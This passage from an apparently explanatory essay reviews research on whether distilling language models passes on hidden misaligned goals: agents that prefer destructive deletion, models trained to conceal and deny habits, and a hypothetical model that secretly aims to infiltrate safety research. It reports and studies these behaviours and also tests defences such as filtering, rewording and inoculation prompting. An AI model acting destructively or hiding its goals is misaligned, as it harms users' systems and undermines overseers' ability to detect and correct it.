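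### Would a smaller student help?

A small student can't reproduce everything its teacher does, so training should favour whatever improves the match most often. If the teacher checks every request for a chance to act on a hidden goal but almost never finds one, the check takes computation and hardly affects the answers. A student with limited capacity would do better to use its weights for something else. This gives some reason to expect training to push the student towards using less computation.

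But the same pressure would also remove rare legitimate skills. It could favour a goal that explains many of the teacher's answers at once, because learning one goal may take fewer weights than learning hundreds of separate habits. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it keeps the set of possible functions the same in every round. In the backdoor experiments, smaller students inherited less of the backdoor, but they also started from different weights than their teachers, so their size may not be the reason.

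### Teachers that prefer to delete things

Researchers have begun to distil deliberately misaligned models, although so far these have had bad habits or simple preferences rather than long-term plans. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) studied agents, which are language models that use tools such as file commands. The researchers trained a teacher on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete or terminate something, then had it do 400 harmless tasks, such as listing directories and writing reports. They discarded every attempt that named a destructive tool or contained a related word, such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained the student on the rest.

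The tests gave the student situations, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or choose a reversible action. The table shows the percentage of cases in which students, and the same models before distillation, behaved destructively. The first three rows give the share of tasks in which the model's first real action was destructive.

| Test | Before distillation | Student |
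|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 1.2 | 35.5 |
| Model with 14 billion parameters | 3.8 | 33.1 |
| Model with 32 billion parameters | 6.6 | 22.8 |
| Several steps with real consequences, something destroyed by the end | 6.4 | 33.9 |

The results varied a lot between training runs. The three 8-billion-parameter students chose a destructive action first in 8.8% to 59.8% of tasks.

Part of the increase came from distillation itself. Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same tasks, with reversible actions in place of the destructive ones. They found from its students that distillation made models somewhat more destructive when they had to act immediately, whatever the teacher preferred. This effect disappeared when the models could investigate first, but the effect of the teacher's preference remained.

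The filter kept only 64, 127 and 245 of the 400 attempts from each of the three destructive teachers with 8 billion parameters, compared with at least 397 from each control teacher. Unlike an untriggered backdoor, the preference evidently affected much of the teachers' ordinary work, including tasks that gave them no reason to delete anything. The attempts that passed the filter may therefore well have contained subtler signs of the preference, which could have passed it to the students.

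The experiment also doesn't support the idea that a smaller student drops more of its teacher's behavior. Dang and colleagues distilled a model with 8 billion parameters into one with 3 billion, and the reverse. The rate of destructive choices rose by 13.0 percentage points in one direction and 14.8 in the other.

Filtering the teacher's outputs assumes that the teacher writes the text the student trains on. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment also transfers in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. The study concludes that the teacher determines where the student's misalignment is strongest, while the data determine how much the student inherits. The kind of task mattered more than the subject. For example, a student whose teacher gave harmful medical advice would be more likely to give harmful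 financial advice than to write harmful summaries of medical articles.

### Keeping the maths and losing the owl

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) report the closest test of Greenblatt's proposal. They wanted a student model to learn mathematics from a stronger teacher without acquiring the teacher's preference for an animal, which stood in for a misaligned goal. The teacher was a Qwen model with a system prompt that made it prefer owls, wolves or elephants, and the student was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The training data was 40% solutions to olympiad problems and 60% answers to ordinary instructions, and a filter removed any examples that mentioned the animal.

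Without further precautions, the student named the teacher's favourite animal 34% of the time. The table shows the results, in per cent, when the researchers changed the training examples.

| Change | Preference for the animal | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 77 |
| Rewording the questions | 22 | 78 |
| Rewording the answers a few paragraphs at a time | 11 | 73 |
| Rewording each answer all at once | 5 | 53 |
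| 1,000 examples used 16 times, instead of 16,000 used once | 2 | About the same as with no change |

Repeating a few examples worked best at blocking a liking for owls. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the student then memorises particular wordings instead of learning the faint signals shared by many different examples, much as Feng and colleagues had found with lists of numbers. Prasanna's team doesn't know whether this would also block something more complex.

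In another method, inoculation prompting, the developer tells the student during training that it loves owls, so that the student associates the preference with the instruction. The developer then removes the instruction. This worked less well when the instruction only mentioned a love of animals in general. It worked well when the instruction named the preference, which a developer can't do without knowing what the hidden goal is.

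The researchers included the ordinary instructions because maths solutions alone hardly transferred the preference. That weak transfer is the clearest support for Greenblatt's idea that the developer can choose inputs that show the skill without the goal. But a fondness for owls is unrelated to algebra, while a desire for high marks might affect how a model writes every proof. Prasanna and colleagues had considered using teachers with broader misalignment, but the ones they trained had become too bad at maths to teach the student much.

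### The cheapest student may be the riskiest

Of Greenblatt's options, the one that uses the least compute is to distil the strong model back into the text predictor it was trained from. The teacher and student then share starting weights, which is when subliminal learning is strongest.

In other experiments, Prasanna and colleagues used 14 Llama models with 70 billion parameters each, all trained to have a hidden habit and to deny it. One teacher became increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on. Its students trained only on single replies, which can't show a change over a conversation. Even so, at their peak, they described the habit more than 80% of the time when asked directly about hidden goals.

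Across all 14 habits, the average peak was 65% for students that started from the model used to make the teachers, and 63% for students that shared only the teachers' original text predictor and had gone through different post-training. It was 18% for a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but that model differed in both size and starting weights, so the comparison can't separate the two. These figures measure how students describe themselves, not whether they act on the habit. Still, they suggest that a developer should also test a student from an unrelated model, even if it takes more compute.

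If the goal does reach the student, gaps in the student's knowledge could still limit the damage. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes a hypothetical model that secretly wants to infiltrate AI safety research. The model could do less harm if it didn't know where researchers hold their discussions or what their tests look like. Unlearning followed by distillation could remove that knowledge even if the developer never discovered the goal.
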